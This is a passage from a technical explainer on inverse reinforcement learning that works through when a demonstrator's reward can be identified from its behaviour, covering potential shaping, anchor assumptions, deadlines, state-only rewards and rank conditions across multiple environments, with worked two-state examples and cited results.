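| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 (reward r′) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 (reward r) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 1 |

The last two columns divide the advantage of heading for state 1 into its immediate and future parts, which always add up to 0.5. Between r′ and r, the demonstrator heads for state 1 partly for the immediate reward and partly for the benefit of being there afterwards. Beyond r, state 1 is even more attractive, but the demonstrator gives up some immediate reward to reach it or stay in it. With d = −1, state 0 is the better place to be, but the demonstrator usually leaves it because it earns 1 for doing so, and usually stays in state 1 because it would lose 1 by leaving. The line extends infinitely in both directions. Adding the same constant to all four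 rewards gives the second free dimension.

### Potential shaping

Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ in a particular way. Let their soft values be v₁ and v₂, and let Φ = v₁ − v₂. Subtracting the formula for one reward from the formula for the other removes the policy and leaves

r₂(s,a) − r₁(s,a) = γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This change is called potential shaping, and Φ is the potential. Designers often give a learning agent extra rewards to guide it towards a goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied potential shaping in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* because these extra rewards can backfire. For example, an agent that gets a bonus for each step towards the goal and no penalty for stepping back can do better by walking back and forth than by reaching the goal.

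The remedy is to pay a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for going from s to s′. Over a whole trajectory, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The agent can't change where it starts, so the bonus shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

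In environment A, a potential of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0 turns r into r′. It adds 0.5 to the reward for every step that leads to state 1 and subtracts 1 from the reward for every step taken from state 1. The subtraction comes one step after the addition, so with γ = 0.5 it is discounted to 0.5 and the two cancel.

Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that, for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator in a single environment, the reward is ambiguous only up to potential shaping. Changing the environment can help narrow down the reward because the formula for r₂ − r₁ contains the transition probabilities. Ng and colleagues' bonus depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it cancels in any environment with the same discount factor. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can include only the average bonus, calculated from one environment's transition probabilities.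 If those probabilities change, the bonuses may no longer cancel, and the two rewards can lead to different behaviour.

### Questions that one environment can answer

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that, in a fixed environment, every feasible reward gives the same difference in value between any two policies, including unobserved ones. This follows from the cancellation above, since shaping adds −Φ(s₀) to both values.

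For example, a demonstrator that starts in state 0 of environment A could follow a policy of always heading for state 1 and staying there, or one of never leaving state 0. Under r, the first policy earns 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, for a discounted total of 1. Under r′, it earns 0.5 on every step, which also comes to 1. The second policy earns 0 under both rewards. The other rewards in the table also give a difference of 1 between the two policies. An observer who has only seen a demonstrator choose correctly 62.2% of the time can therefore work out how much better the demonstrator would do by always heading for state 1.

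Rawat and Rust point out that some predictions about changed circumstances are also safe, such as those about the effect of a new payment of known size in an otherwise unchanged environment. If somebody offers the two-state demonstrator an extra 0.5 for staying in state 1, every reward in the table predicts that it will stay there 76% of the time and leave state 0 66% of the time. Adding the same payment to two rewards doesn't affect the difference between them, so they still differ only by potential shaping. If the transition probabilities or the discount factor change instead, the rewards may predict different behaviour.

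### The same result in economics

Economists had already studied this problem using dynamic discrete choice models. In random-utility models, part of each option's value is known only to the person choosing. In a 1987 study of bus-engine replacement, John Rust extended these models from single choices to decisions with lasting consequences.

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model is equivalent to the maximum causal entropy model when the hidden payments are independent Gumbel variables, as described earlier, with mean zero and λ = 1. The chosen action's hidden payment then averages −log π(a|s). In environment A this is 0.47 for the popular action and 0.97 for the unpopular one, which the person chooses only when its hidden payment is unusually high. Averaged over the person's choices, the hidden payment equals the entropy bonus, and the two models cannot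 be distinguished using any record of states and actions.

Rust estimated the reward by a cycle much like that of Ziebart and colleagues, solving the whole decision problem again for every new guess. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to avoid this repetition. They used the fact that

λ log( π(a|s)/π(a′|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′),

so the frequencies of people's choices directly give the differences in value between their options. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, built on this idea to establish how much of the model such data leave undetermined. Kang credits them with showing that two rewards lead to the same choices only if they differ by potential shaping, 19 years before Cao and colleagues stated the result for entropy-regularised agents.

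Economists often face a harder problem because they may not know a person's discount factor or beliefs about the consequences of each action. Even if an observer knew that the two-state demonstrator cared only about being in state 1, the figure of 62.2% would fit a reward of 1 with γ = 0.5 or a reward of about 0.56 with γ = 0.9. Researchers commonly treat the discount factor as known and assume that people's beliefs match the real transition probabilities. Sometimes they can assume the reward and infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers took winning the game as the reward and inferred what servers believed about their chances with each type of serve.

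### Filling in the missing values

Since the policy leaves n numbers undetermined, economists usually supply n numbers themselves. They pick one action in each state, called the anchor action, and assume that they know its reward, which they often set to zero. Applying the theorem's formula to the anchor action a_s gives

v(s) = r(s,a_s) − λ log π(a_s|s) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′|s,a_s) v(s′).

The soft values are the only unknowns, and each state gives one linear equation. Because γ is below 1, these equations have exactly one solution. Substituting that solution into the formula gives the reward of every other action.

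Suppose the demonstrator's true reward in environment A is r, which is 1 in state 1, and an economist assumes that the reward for staying is always zero. The equations become v(0) = 0.974 + 0.5v(0) and v(1) = 0.474 + 0.5v(1), so v(0) is 1.948 and v(1) is 0.948. This is the table's first row, where the reward is 1 for leaving state 0 and -1 for leaving state 1. If the economist instead assumes that the reward for moving is always zero, the reward for staying is -1/3 in state 0 and 1/3 in state 1. Both answers reproduce the policy exactly, but neither is the true reward.

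Kang describes the anchor assumption as a normalisation, meaning that it does not limit the preferences the model can represent. This is fair within one environment, where any policy of this kind fits some reward that satisfies the assumption. Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous" because it can give wrong predictions in other environments. For example, if the demonstrator stopped caring about the future (γ = 0), it would be indifferent between its two actions under the true reward r. The economist who assumed that staying has zero reward would instead predict a 73% chance of it leaving state 0.

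An anchor is more convincing when there is independent evidence for its reward. In Rust's model, the anchor is the decision to replace the engine, and the replacement cost is part of the model's specification. Rawat and Rust also describe a study of serialised fiction in which readers can stop reading for good. The researchers set the reward for stopping, and the value of everything afterwards, to zero.

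*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends the approach to any known weighted average of the rewards in each state. One option is to set the unweighted average to zero, which in environment A gives r′ minus 0.25. Another is to estimate the average from data on outcomes. In medicine, for example, records may show how patients in each condition fared on average under standard care, even if they don't link individual outcomes to treatments. If similar records showed that the two-state demonstrator averaged a reward of 0 in state 0 and 1 in state 1, r would be the only feasible reward. An observer without such records can narrow the class of possible rewards or watch the demonstrator in a second environment.

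## Restricting the reward instead of adding environments

A policy in one environment fits any soft value v, and each v gives a different reward. An observer who cannot watch the demonstrator in another environment has to narrow the possibilities by making assumptions about the reward. Researchers have studied rewards that depend only on the state, rewards that stay fixed as a known deadline approaches, and rewards that rarely change or have few components. Under suitable conditions, such an assumption can single out one reward, but that reward may be wrong if the assumption is false.

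### Rewards that depend only on the state

If the reward does not depend on the action, the formula for the feasible rewards must give the same number for every action in a state. Setting the formula for an action a equal to the formula for a reference action a₀ gives

λ log( π(a|s)/π(a₀|s) ) = γ Σ_{s′} [ T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a₀) ] v(s′).

Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if some v solves these equations for every state and action. The left-hand side is the advantage of a over a₀. Because a state-only reward gives both actions the same immediate reward, the advantage must come entirely from the states that follow.

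In environment A, the demonstrator heads for state 1 with probability 62.2% from either state, which corresponds to an advantage of 0.5. Both equations become 0.5 = 0.5d, where d is v(1) − v(0). So d is 1, and r is the only reward depending on state alone that fits this behavior, up to a constant.

With n states and k actions there are n(k − 1) equations for n unknowns, so many policies fit no state-only reward. Suppose the demonstrator still left state 0 62.2% of the time but stayed in state 1 73.1% of the time. The equations would then require d to be both 1 and 2. Cao and colleagues suggest the least-squares solution, which keeps the reward's dependence on the action small. Here it gives d = 1.5, and heading for state 1 lowers the reward by 0.25 in state 0 and raises it by 0.25 in state 1.

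A policy can pass this test even though the true reward depends on the action. In environment A, a demonstrator rewarded for its actions (r′) behaves exactly as it would under r, so the observer would wrongly infer r. If the two actions then swapped their effects, the observer would expect the demonstrator in state 0 to choose "move" 38% of the time, but it would actually do so 62% of the time.

### When the state-only reward is unique

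The equations may also have several solutions. Suppose some non-constant v gives all actions in each state the same expected next value. An observer could then add v to a solution and still satisfy the equations, but would get a different reward. Cao and colleagues show that the state-only reward is unique up to a constant exactly when no such v exists.

If transitions are deterministic, one can check this condition on a graph. Two states are linked if the demonstrator can reach each of them in one step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Cao and colleagues call an environment reward-decomposable if all its states are linked. Environment A is reward-decomposable because both of its states are one step from state 0.

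In another example, there are three states, X, Y and Z. From X the demonstrator can go to Y or Z, from Y only to X, and from Z only to Y. Y and Z are linked because both can follow X. X is not linked to either, because only Y leads to X and Y leads nowhere else. With γ = 0.5, adding 1 to the reward in X, −2 in Y and −1 in Z has no effect on behaviour. The discounted changes cancel on both routes from X back to X, since 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0 through Y and 1 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0 through Z and then Y. If the demonstrator could also stay in X, all three states would be linked and the reward would be unique.

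Links between states are not enough to identify the reward when transitions are random. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) describes an environment where every action leads to every state with equal probability. All the states are linked, but the demonstrator cannot influence where it goes, so it acts at random even if one state's reward is 10 higher than the rest. Cao and colleagues therefore also require that each state in a random environment have as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

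This corrects an earlier theorem in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). The theorem used a similar condition on links, called decomposability, but did not make clear what the actions had to be able to do. Its proof assumed that all states that can follow a given state must have the same potential. In a random environment, only the average potential after each action has to match, so the potentials of those states can differ.

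### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Fu and colleagues wanted a method for environments that are too large to write out as a table and whose transition probabilities are unknown. Their adversarial inverse reinforcement learning alternates between two tasks. One is to train a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from those of a learned policy π. The other is to train the policy so that the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. The discriminator has the form

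D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π(a|s) ),

where f is a neural network. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s), so the policy maximises f plus entropy. If training succeeds, D is ½ everywhere and f equals log π(a|s). This is the trivial reward from the previous section.

To get a more useful reward, Fu and colleagues split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

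The function h can absorb potential shaping, leaving g as the inferred reward. If the true reward depends only on the state, and the environment is deterministic and reward-decomposable, then g recovers the true reward and h recovers the soft value, each up to a constant.

They first tested the method on random environments with 16 states and four actions, where only one state gave a reward. The state-only version recovered that reward and led to optimal behaviour under new transition probabilities. A version in which g could depend on the action did only slightly better than random choice.

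Two harder tests used simulated physics. In one, an agent learned from demonstrations in a maze where it had to go round a wall on the left, and then faced a maze where it had to go round on the right. In the other, the demonstrator was a four-legged "ant" running forwards, and the new environment disabled and shrank two of its legs. Fu and colleagues report these average scores in the new environments over five runs:

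| Method | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrator's policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Adversarial guided cost learning, state-only | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, any reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, state-only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward worked almost as well as the true one in the maze. It was also the only inferred reward with which the disabled ant learned to crawl on its hind legs, but the ant scored less than half as much as it did with the true reward.

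Restricting the reward to states can also hurt performance when the environment stays the same. On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running task, the state-only version scored 892 in the original environment, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version and 1,811 for the demonstrator. A state-only reward cannot include a penalty for effort, for instance, because effort depends on the action.

Later results on transfer were mixed. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024) cites three studies from 2020 to 2022 in which the method's rewards transferred poorly in some settings. It attributes the poor transfer to the learning algorithm. Off-policy algorithms reuse data from other policies, which makes their updates noisier. The paper therefore recommends an on-policy algorithm for inferring the reward and an off-policy one for using it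 in the new environment, and reports that this combination improved transfer considerably.

Their argument that ambiguity is not the problem is weaker. They propose replacing decomposability with the condition that T_π − I has rank n − 1, where T_π is the transition matrix under the demonstrator's policy, and show that large random matrices almost always satisfy this condition. But the environment with states X, Y and Z also satisfies it, and its state-only reward is not unique. Averaging the transitions over the policy discards the differences between actions, which the observer learns from.

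A reward learned from one environment can sometimes transfer to others even if it remains ambiguous. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward inferred from one demonstrator transfers to small changes in the transition probabilities. Its conditions for transfer to arbitrary changes require at least two demonstrators in sufficiently different environments.

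### A fixed reward and a known deadline

So far we have assumed that the demonstrator acts forever. Suppose instead that it acts for exactly N steps and that its reward r(s,a) is the same at every step. Its policy now depends on how many steps are left. If the final state carries no extra reward, the demonstrator acts on the last step as if γ were 0, so observing it through to the last step is a little like observing it with two discount factors.

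In environment A, a demonstrator with reward r heads for state 1 with probability 62.2% on every step except the last, when it chooses at random because both actions give the same reward. With reward r′, the probability is 62.2% on every step, including the last. The last step therefore distinguishes r from r′, which are indistinguishable without a deadline.

The deadline helps because it lets potential shaping change the demonstrator's behaviour. Over N steps the shaping bonuses add up to γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), and the first term depends on the final state s_N, which the demonstrator can influence.

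Kim and colleagues analysed deterministic environments with a known starting state. The trajectory formula from 2008 is exact in this case, so comparing the probabilities of two sequences of states and actions gives the difference between their total rewards. Each comparison gives an equation that the individual rewards must satisfy.

The environment with states X, Y and Z, which Cao and colleagues use as an example, shows how this works. Let the demonstrator start in X with N = 7 and γ = 1, and suppose for simplicity that the states pay x, y and z whatever the action. Three possible routes are:

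- X, Z, Y, X, Z, Y, X, which pays 3x + 2y + 2z
- X, Y, X, Z, Y, X, Y, which pays 3x + 3y + z
- X, Y, X, Y, X, Y, X, which pays 4x + 3y.

Comparing the second route with the first gives y − z, and comparing the third with the first gives x + y − 2z. Together, these differences determine all three rewards up to a constant, which would be impossible without a deadline, however many observations we had.

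The seven steps come from the environment's two loops. One goes from X to Y and back in two steps, and the other passes through Z and takes three. Since 2 and 3 have no common factor, the demonstrator can combine the loops to arrive in any state at the same late step. If Z led to X instead of Y, every loop would take two steps and no deadline would identify the reward.

Kim and colleagues prove that this rule holds for all deterministic environments in which the demonstrator can get from any state to any other. A long enough horizon identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if the lengths of the loops have no common factor above 1. If the demonstrator can reach every state-action pair in exactly m steps, a horizon of 2m is long enough. A single state where the demonstrator can stay put creates a loop of length 1, which is enough to meet the condition. Kim and colleagues advise neuroscientists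 to let a mouse stand still in a maze if they want to infer what it wants from its behaviour.

Kim and colleagues left random environments as an open question, and Cao and colleagues extended the result to them. Each sequence of actions produces a list of the expected discounted number of visits to each state. If the demonstrator could be in any state on the last step, the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when n of these lists are linearly independent.

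All of this requires the observer to know whether the demonstrator is aware of the deadline and how it values the state it ends up in. Suppose the demonstrator in environment A has reward r but doesn't know about the deadline. On the last step, it will still head for state 1 with probability 62.2%, and the observer will wrongly conclude that its reward is r′. The same happens if the demonstrator knows about the deadline but places a value of 1 on ending up in state 1. This mistake is the opposite of the one caused by the state-only assumption. The observer also needs many separate runs, because the policy can be different at every step.

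### Rewards that rarely change or have few components

If the reward can change from step to step, the deadline no longer helps determine it. The soft value of each state at each step can be anything, which leaves nN numbers undetermined. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, look for the simplest of the possible rewards.

One of their methods finds a reward that changes as few times as possible. It works backwards from the deadline, first finding the longest final stretch over which a constant reward can explain the policy. It then does the same for the time before that stretch, and repeats until it reaches the start. Making each stretch as long as possible never forces an extra change elsewhere, because potential shaping can adapt a constant reward to whatever values follow it. The method therefore finds the minimum number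 of changes, and it runs in polynomial time.

Shehab and colleagues tested it in a 5 × 5 grid with random wind, where the demonstrator had 50 steps and its reward changed five times. Given the exact policy, the method found all five changes for each of ten random rewards. When it had to estimate the policy from simulated runs, it needed a great deal of data:

| Number of runs | Average number of changes found |
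|---|---|
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 1.1 |

With less data, the method has to allow for larger errors in the estimated policy, so a reward with fewer changes fits within the margin of error. An observer with too little data could easily conclude that the demonstrator's preferences are stable when they actually change.

Their other method assumes that the reward at each step is a weighted sum of a few features, which the observer does not know in advance. The matrix whose columns are the rewards at each step therefore has a low rank. Minimising the rank directly is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute.

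In the test, the demonstrator valued a home cell and a water cell by amounts that drifted over time. The researchers inferred its reward from the exact policy in an open grid and used it to predict behaviour in two new grids. One had barriers, and the other had "sticky" cells that were hard to leave. They measured how probable each prediction made the demonstrator's new behaviour, on a logarithmic scale where numbers closer to zero are better:

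| Basis of the prediction | Barriers | Sticky cells |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Few unknown features | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, an earlier method for drifting rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |
| Constant reward, with the correct features supplied | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Policy from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |

Shehab and colleagues made predictions close to those of the true reward, but they had designed the experiment so that two features were enough. The constant-reward method shows how much a false restriction can hurt predictions. Even with the correct features, it predicted worse in both grids than assuming that the demonstrator would keep behaving as it had in the open grid.

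A preference for simple explanations can select the wrong reward even when the policy is known exactly. The earlier demonstrator in environment A has reward r and places a value of 1 on ending up in state 1. With γ = 0.5, this adds 0.5 to the reward for heading there on the last step, so its reward changes once. But r′ explains the same behaviour without any change, so a search for the fewest changes will select r′. If the two actions swapped their effects, this demonstrator would still head for state 1 with probability 62.2%, whereas r′ predicts 37.8%.

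## Two environments that share a reward

The demonstrator's behaviour in environment A fits a line of rewards, even if we treat rewards that differ only by a constant as the same. An observer can find the right one by watching the same demonstrator in an environment where its actions have different effects.

In environment B, moves are unreliable. If the demonstrator chooses "move", it reaches the other state half the time and otherwise remains where it is. "Stay" always works, and γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, as in A. In A, rewards r and r′ both predict that the demonstrator heads for state 1 with probability 62.2%. (Reward r pays 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, while r′ pays 0.5 for choosing "move" in state 0 or "stay" in state 1.)

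In B, the two rewards lead to different behavior. Under r′, the demonstrator gets its 0.5 for choosing "move" whether or not the move succeeds. The two states are still equally valuable, so it heads for state 1 as often as before. Under r, it benefits only from being in state 1, and its choice now changes the chance of being there next by 0.5 instead of 1. State 1 is worth 4/3 more than state 0, instead of 1 more, because the demonstrator takes longer to get from one to the other. The advantage of heading for state 1 is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 × 4/3 = 1/3, and the probability of doing so falls to 58.3%.

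Two numbers describe every reward that fits the behaviour in A, up to a constant. Let x be the extra reward, the same in both states, for heading for state 1, and let y be the reward for staying in state 1 minus the reward for staying in state 0. In A, state 1 is worth y − x more than state 0, so the advantage of heading for state 1 is x + 0.5(y − x), or (x + y)/2. In B, state 1 is worth 4/3 × (y − x) more than state 0, so the advantage is x + 0.25 × 4/3 × (y − x), or (2x + y)/3.

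If the demonstrator's reward is r, the observer sees it head for state 1 62.2% of the time in A and 58.3% of the time in B. These figures correspond to advantages of 1/2 and 1/3, which give

x + y = 1

x + y/2 = 1/2.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives y = 1, so x = 0. Only r fits both environments, up to a constant. Each reward in the earlier table, where d was the difference between the soft values of the two states in A, predicts a different probability in B:

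| d | x | y | Heads for state 1 in A | Heads for state 1 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 62.2% | 66.1% |
| 0 (reward r′) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 62.2% | 60.3% |
| 1 (reward r) | 0 | 1 | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 62.2% | 54.2% |

### A linear system for the soft values

The same method works for any number of states and actions. Suppose the observer knows the demonstrator's policies π₁ and π₂ in two environments with the same states and actions. The environments have transition probabilities T₁ and T₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. The formula for the feasible rewards applies in each environment, with a different soft value in each:

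r(s,a) = λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_{s′} T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′)

r(s,a) = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_{s′} T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′).

Because the reward is the same, the right-hand sides must be equal. Rearranging gives

[ v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_{s′} T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) ] − [ v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_{s′} T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′) ] = λ log( π₂(a|s)/π₁(a|s) ).

The soft values are the only unknowns, so n states and k actions give nk equations in 2n unknowns. The equations are linear, even though the soft Bellman equations are not, because the logarithms contain only probabilities that the observer knows. Once the observer finds v₁, the first formula gives the reward.

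The system may have more than one solution. Any two solutions differ by a pair of functions, w₁ and w₂, that satisfy the same equations with zero on the right-hand side:

w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ_{s′} T₁(s′|s,a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ_{s′} T₂(s′|s,a) w₂(s′) for every s and a.

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if this can hold only when at least one of w₁ and w₂ is constant. They prove that if two demonstrators share a reward and their environments are value-distinguishing, either no reward fits both policies or exactly one does, up to a constant.

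If one of the functions is constant, the other must be too. If w₁ equals c in every state, the left-hand side is (1 − γ₁)c, and the only w₂ that makes the right-hand side equal to this in every state is the constant c(1 − γ₁)/(1 − γ₂). The rewards of the two solutions then differ by (1 − γ₁)c for every state and action.

The theorem applies both to two agents with the same reward and to one agent observed in both environments. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) suggest observing a single agent as its environment changes, as long as it adapts to the changes and its reward stays the same. They expect this to be useful in economics and finance, where conditions change constantly.

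### The rank condition

The value-distinguishing condition is hard to check directly, because it refers to every possible pair of functions. Rolland and colleagues turned it into a calculation. Let T₁(a) be the n × n matrix of transition probabilities in the first environment when the agent takes action a, let T₂(a) be the same for the second, and let I be the identity matrix. Put these blocks side by side for each action, and stack the results:

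[ I − γ₁T₁(a₁)   I − γ₂T₂(a₁) ]

[ I − γ₁T₁(a₂)   I − γ₂T₂(a₂) ]

[ …   … ]

[ I − γ₁T₁(a_k)   I − γ₂T₂(a_k) ]

This matrix has nk rows and 2n columns. Its rank is the largest number of linearly independent columns, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. Rolland and colleagues prove that the two policies identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2n − 1. They also show that this rank condition is equivalent to the value-distinguishing condition.

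The rank can never be 2n. The probabilities in each row of a transition matrix add up to 1, so raising v₁ by c/(1 − γ₁) in every state and v₂ by c/(1 − γ₂) leaves every equation satisfied. Adding c to every reward changes the soft values in this way, but doesn't change the demonstrator's behavior in these two environments or any others. Cao and colleagues note that an observer could determine the constant only by observing the reward or the soft value directly in at least one state.

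In the two-state example, the rank must be 3, which is easy to check by hand. "Stay" has the same effect in A and B, so its equations reduce to 0.5w₁(s) = 0.5w₂(s), and the two functions must be equal in each state. Calling both of them w, the equation for moving out of state 0 becomes

w(0) − 0.5w(1) = 0.75w(0) − 0.25w(1),

which requires w(0) = w(1). Only constants are left, so A and B satisfy the condition.

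The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so an observer can check whether two environments are suitable before watching anyone act in them. The result doesn't depend on the demonstrator's reward or on how randomly it acts. Rolland and colleagues show that the condition also stays the same if the demonstrator maximises its reward minus some other smooth, strongly convex penalty on its policy, instead of adding an entropy bonus. Changing the penalty affects only the right-hand side of the equations.

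If the condition holds, the observer can set one soft value to zero, solve for the rest by least squares and substitute v₁ into the formula for the reward. (The published pseudocode skips the first step, so it inverts a matrix that has no inverse, and it reverses two signs in the last step.)

A third environment adds n unknown soft values and nk equations, which set its formula for the reward equal to the first environment's. The required rank is then 3n − 1, and for m environments it is mn − 1. Extra environments can only narrow the set of feasible rewards, but some families of environments never reach the required rank, for example when part of the state, such as the weather, evolves regardless of the agent's actions.

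### Intersecting the feasible sets

The rank condition also has a geometric meaning. A reward is a list of nk numbers, or a point in nk-dimensional space. Watching the demonstrator in one environment narrows the reward to an n-dimensional flat region, which contains every reward formed by adding a potential shaping to the true reward. A second environment gives another flat region through the true reward, usually tilted differently because the average shaping bonuses depend on the transition probabilities. The observer keeps only the rewards in both regions.

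The potential shapings of an environment form a subspace. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states that the two environments identify the reward up to a constant exactly when their subspaces have only the constant rewards in common. This matters because, by an earlier result the paper cites, the inferred reward is sure to work perfectly after every small change in the transition probabilities if and only if the observer has identified the reward up to a constant.

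In the two-state example, the reward space has four dimensions, or three after ignoring the constant. The behaviour in A is consistent with one line of rewards in this space, and the behaviour in B with another. The two lines cross at r.

This picture also suggests why two environments are usually enough. Ignoring the constant, each region has n − 1 dimensions in a space of nk − 1 dimensions. If the agent has at least two actions, the space is large enough for the two regions to cross at a single point. They share more than one point only if the environments are related in some special way, such as by being identical.

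Villin and colleagues describe the same geometry in terms of what the observer learns. In each environment, some changes to the reward would alter the demonstrator's behaviour, and Villin and colleagues call the span of these changes the identifiable subspace. The observer learns the part of the reward that lies in this subspace, and combining several environments extends this to the part that lies in the sum of their subspaces.

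*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves more generally that if each of two data sources resolves some ambiguity that the other doesn't, using both leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. The paper adds that most kinds of data from a single environment seem to leave similar ambiguity, and suggests using data from several environments instead.

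### When only the discount factor differs

Two demonstrators may have the same reward and face the same transition probabilities, but differ in how much they value the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of intensive care teams, some of which take patients off ventilators more aggressively than others. Yao and colleagues interpret the more aggressive teams as giving more weight to immediate changes in the patient's condition, which means they have a smaller discount factor.

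Because the discount factor is part of the environment, the rank condition covers this case, and Rolland and colleagues show that it takes a simpler form. Suppose a pair w₁, w₂ satisfies the equations with zero on the right-hand side. With the same transition matrix T(a) for both demonstrators, these become

w₁ − w₂ = T(a)(γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂) for every action a.

The left-hand side does not depend on the action, so the function u = γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂ must have the same expected value in the next state whichever action the agent takes. If only constant functions have this property, u equals some constant c, so w₁ − w₂ equals c too, and both w₁ and w₂ must be constant. Conversely, any non-constant u with this property yields a non-constant pair. So two different discount factors identify the reward up to a constant if and only if no non-constant u has this property. Equivalently, the matrix that stacks the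 differences T(a₁) − T(a) for all the other actions a must have rank n − 1.

Under the same condition, a single demonstrator in one environment is enough to identify a reward that depends only on the state. Here the reward may also depend on the action, because the second discount factor makes that restriction unnecessary.

Environment A passes the test, since its two actions always lead to different states. If γ is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the demonstrator heads for state 1 with probability 71.1% under r, but still 62.2% under r′. A more patient demonstrator gives more weight to the value of the next state, which makes no difference under r′ because both states are equally valuable.

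Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors are always enough in a classic control problem where the state is a single number, the action shifts it by an amount proportional to the action's size, the noise is Gaussian and the reward is quadratic in the state and action. With finitely many states, two discount factors can fail, as they do in the environment with states X, Y and Z, because its state-only reward is not unique.

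Rolland and colleagues give another example, with three states and two actions. Both actions have the same chance of leading to the third state: 30% from the first state, 20% from the second and 50% from the third. The agent can affect this chance only indirectly, by choosing between the first two states. With any two discount factors, the rank is 4, but identifying the reward requires a rank of 5. Adding a third discount factor raises the rank to 8, the 3n − 1 required for three environments, so three demonstrators are enough to identify the reward, although no two of them are.

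Besides adding a constant, one kind of change to the reward leaves behavior the same at both observed discount factors, γ₁ and γ₂. For a demonstrator with discount factor γ, this change is equivalent to altering the immediate rewards by amounts proportional to (γ − γ₁)(γ − γ₂). This product is zero only at γ₁ and γ₂, so the change would affect the behavior of a demonstrator with any other discount factor.

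### Data that contradict the model

In one environment, any policy that gives every action a positive probability fits some reward, so no behaviour of this kind can show that the maximum causal entropy model is wrong. With two environments this changes. The system has nk equations, but only 2n − 1 of them are needed to find the soft values up to the constant. The other

nk − 2n + 1

equations are surplus, and the two policies will satisfy them only if some reward explains both. Counting the data gives the same number. Two policies supply 2n(k − 1) independent probabilities, and the reward has nk − 1 unknown numbers once the constant is set aside. This is why the theorem of Cao and colleagues allows for the possibility that no reward fits.

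The two-state example has one surplus equation. In A, the future part of the advantage of heading for state 1 is the same from either state, and this is also true in B. If the total advantage differs between the two states, the difference must come from the immediate rewards, which are the same in A and B. The equation is therefore

(advantage in state 0) − (advantage in state 1) in A = (advantage in state 0) − (advantage in state 1) in B.

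In A, the demonstrator's advantage is 0.5 in both states, so the difference is zero. Suppose that in B it headed for state 1 with probability 0.583 from state 0, but stayed in state 1 with probability 0.7. Its advantages would be 0.33 and 0.85, and no reward could explain its behaviour in both environments.

A violation like this shows that one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which one. The demonstrator may want different things in the two environments or choose more erratically in one of them, or the observer may have the wrong transition probabilities. In practice the observer estimates the policies from limited data, so the surplus equations never hold exactly, and the observer has to judge whether the discrepancy is too large to be sampling error.

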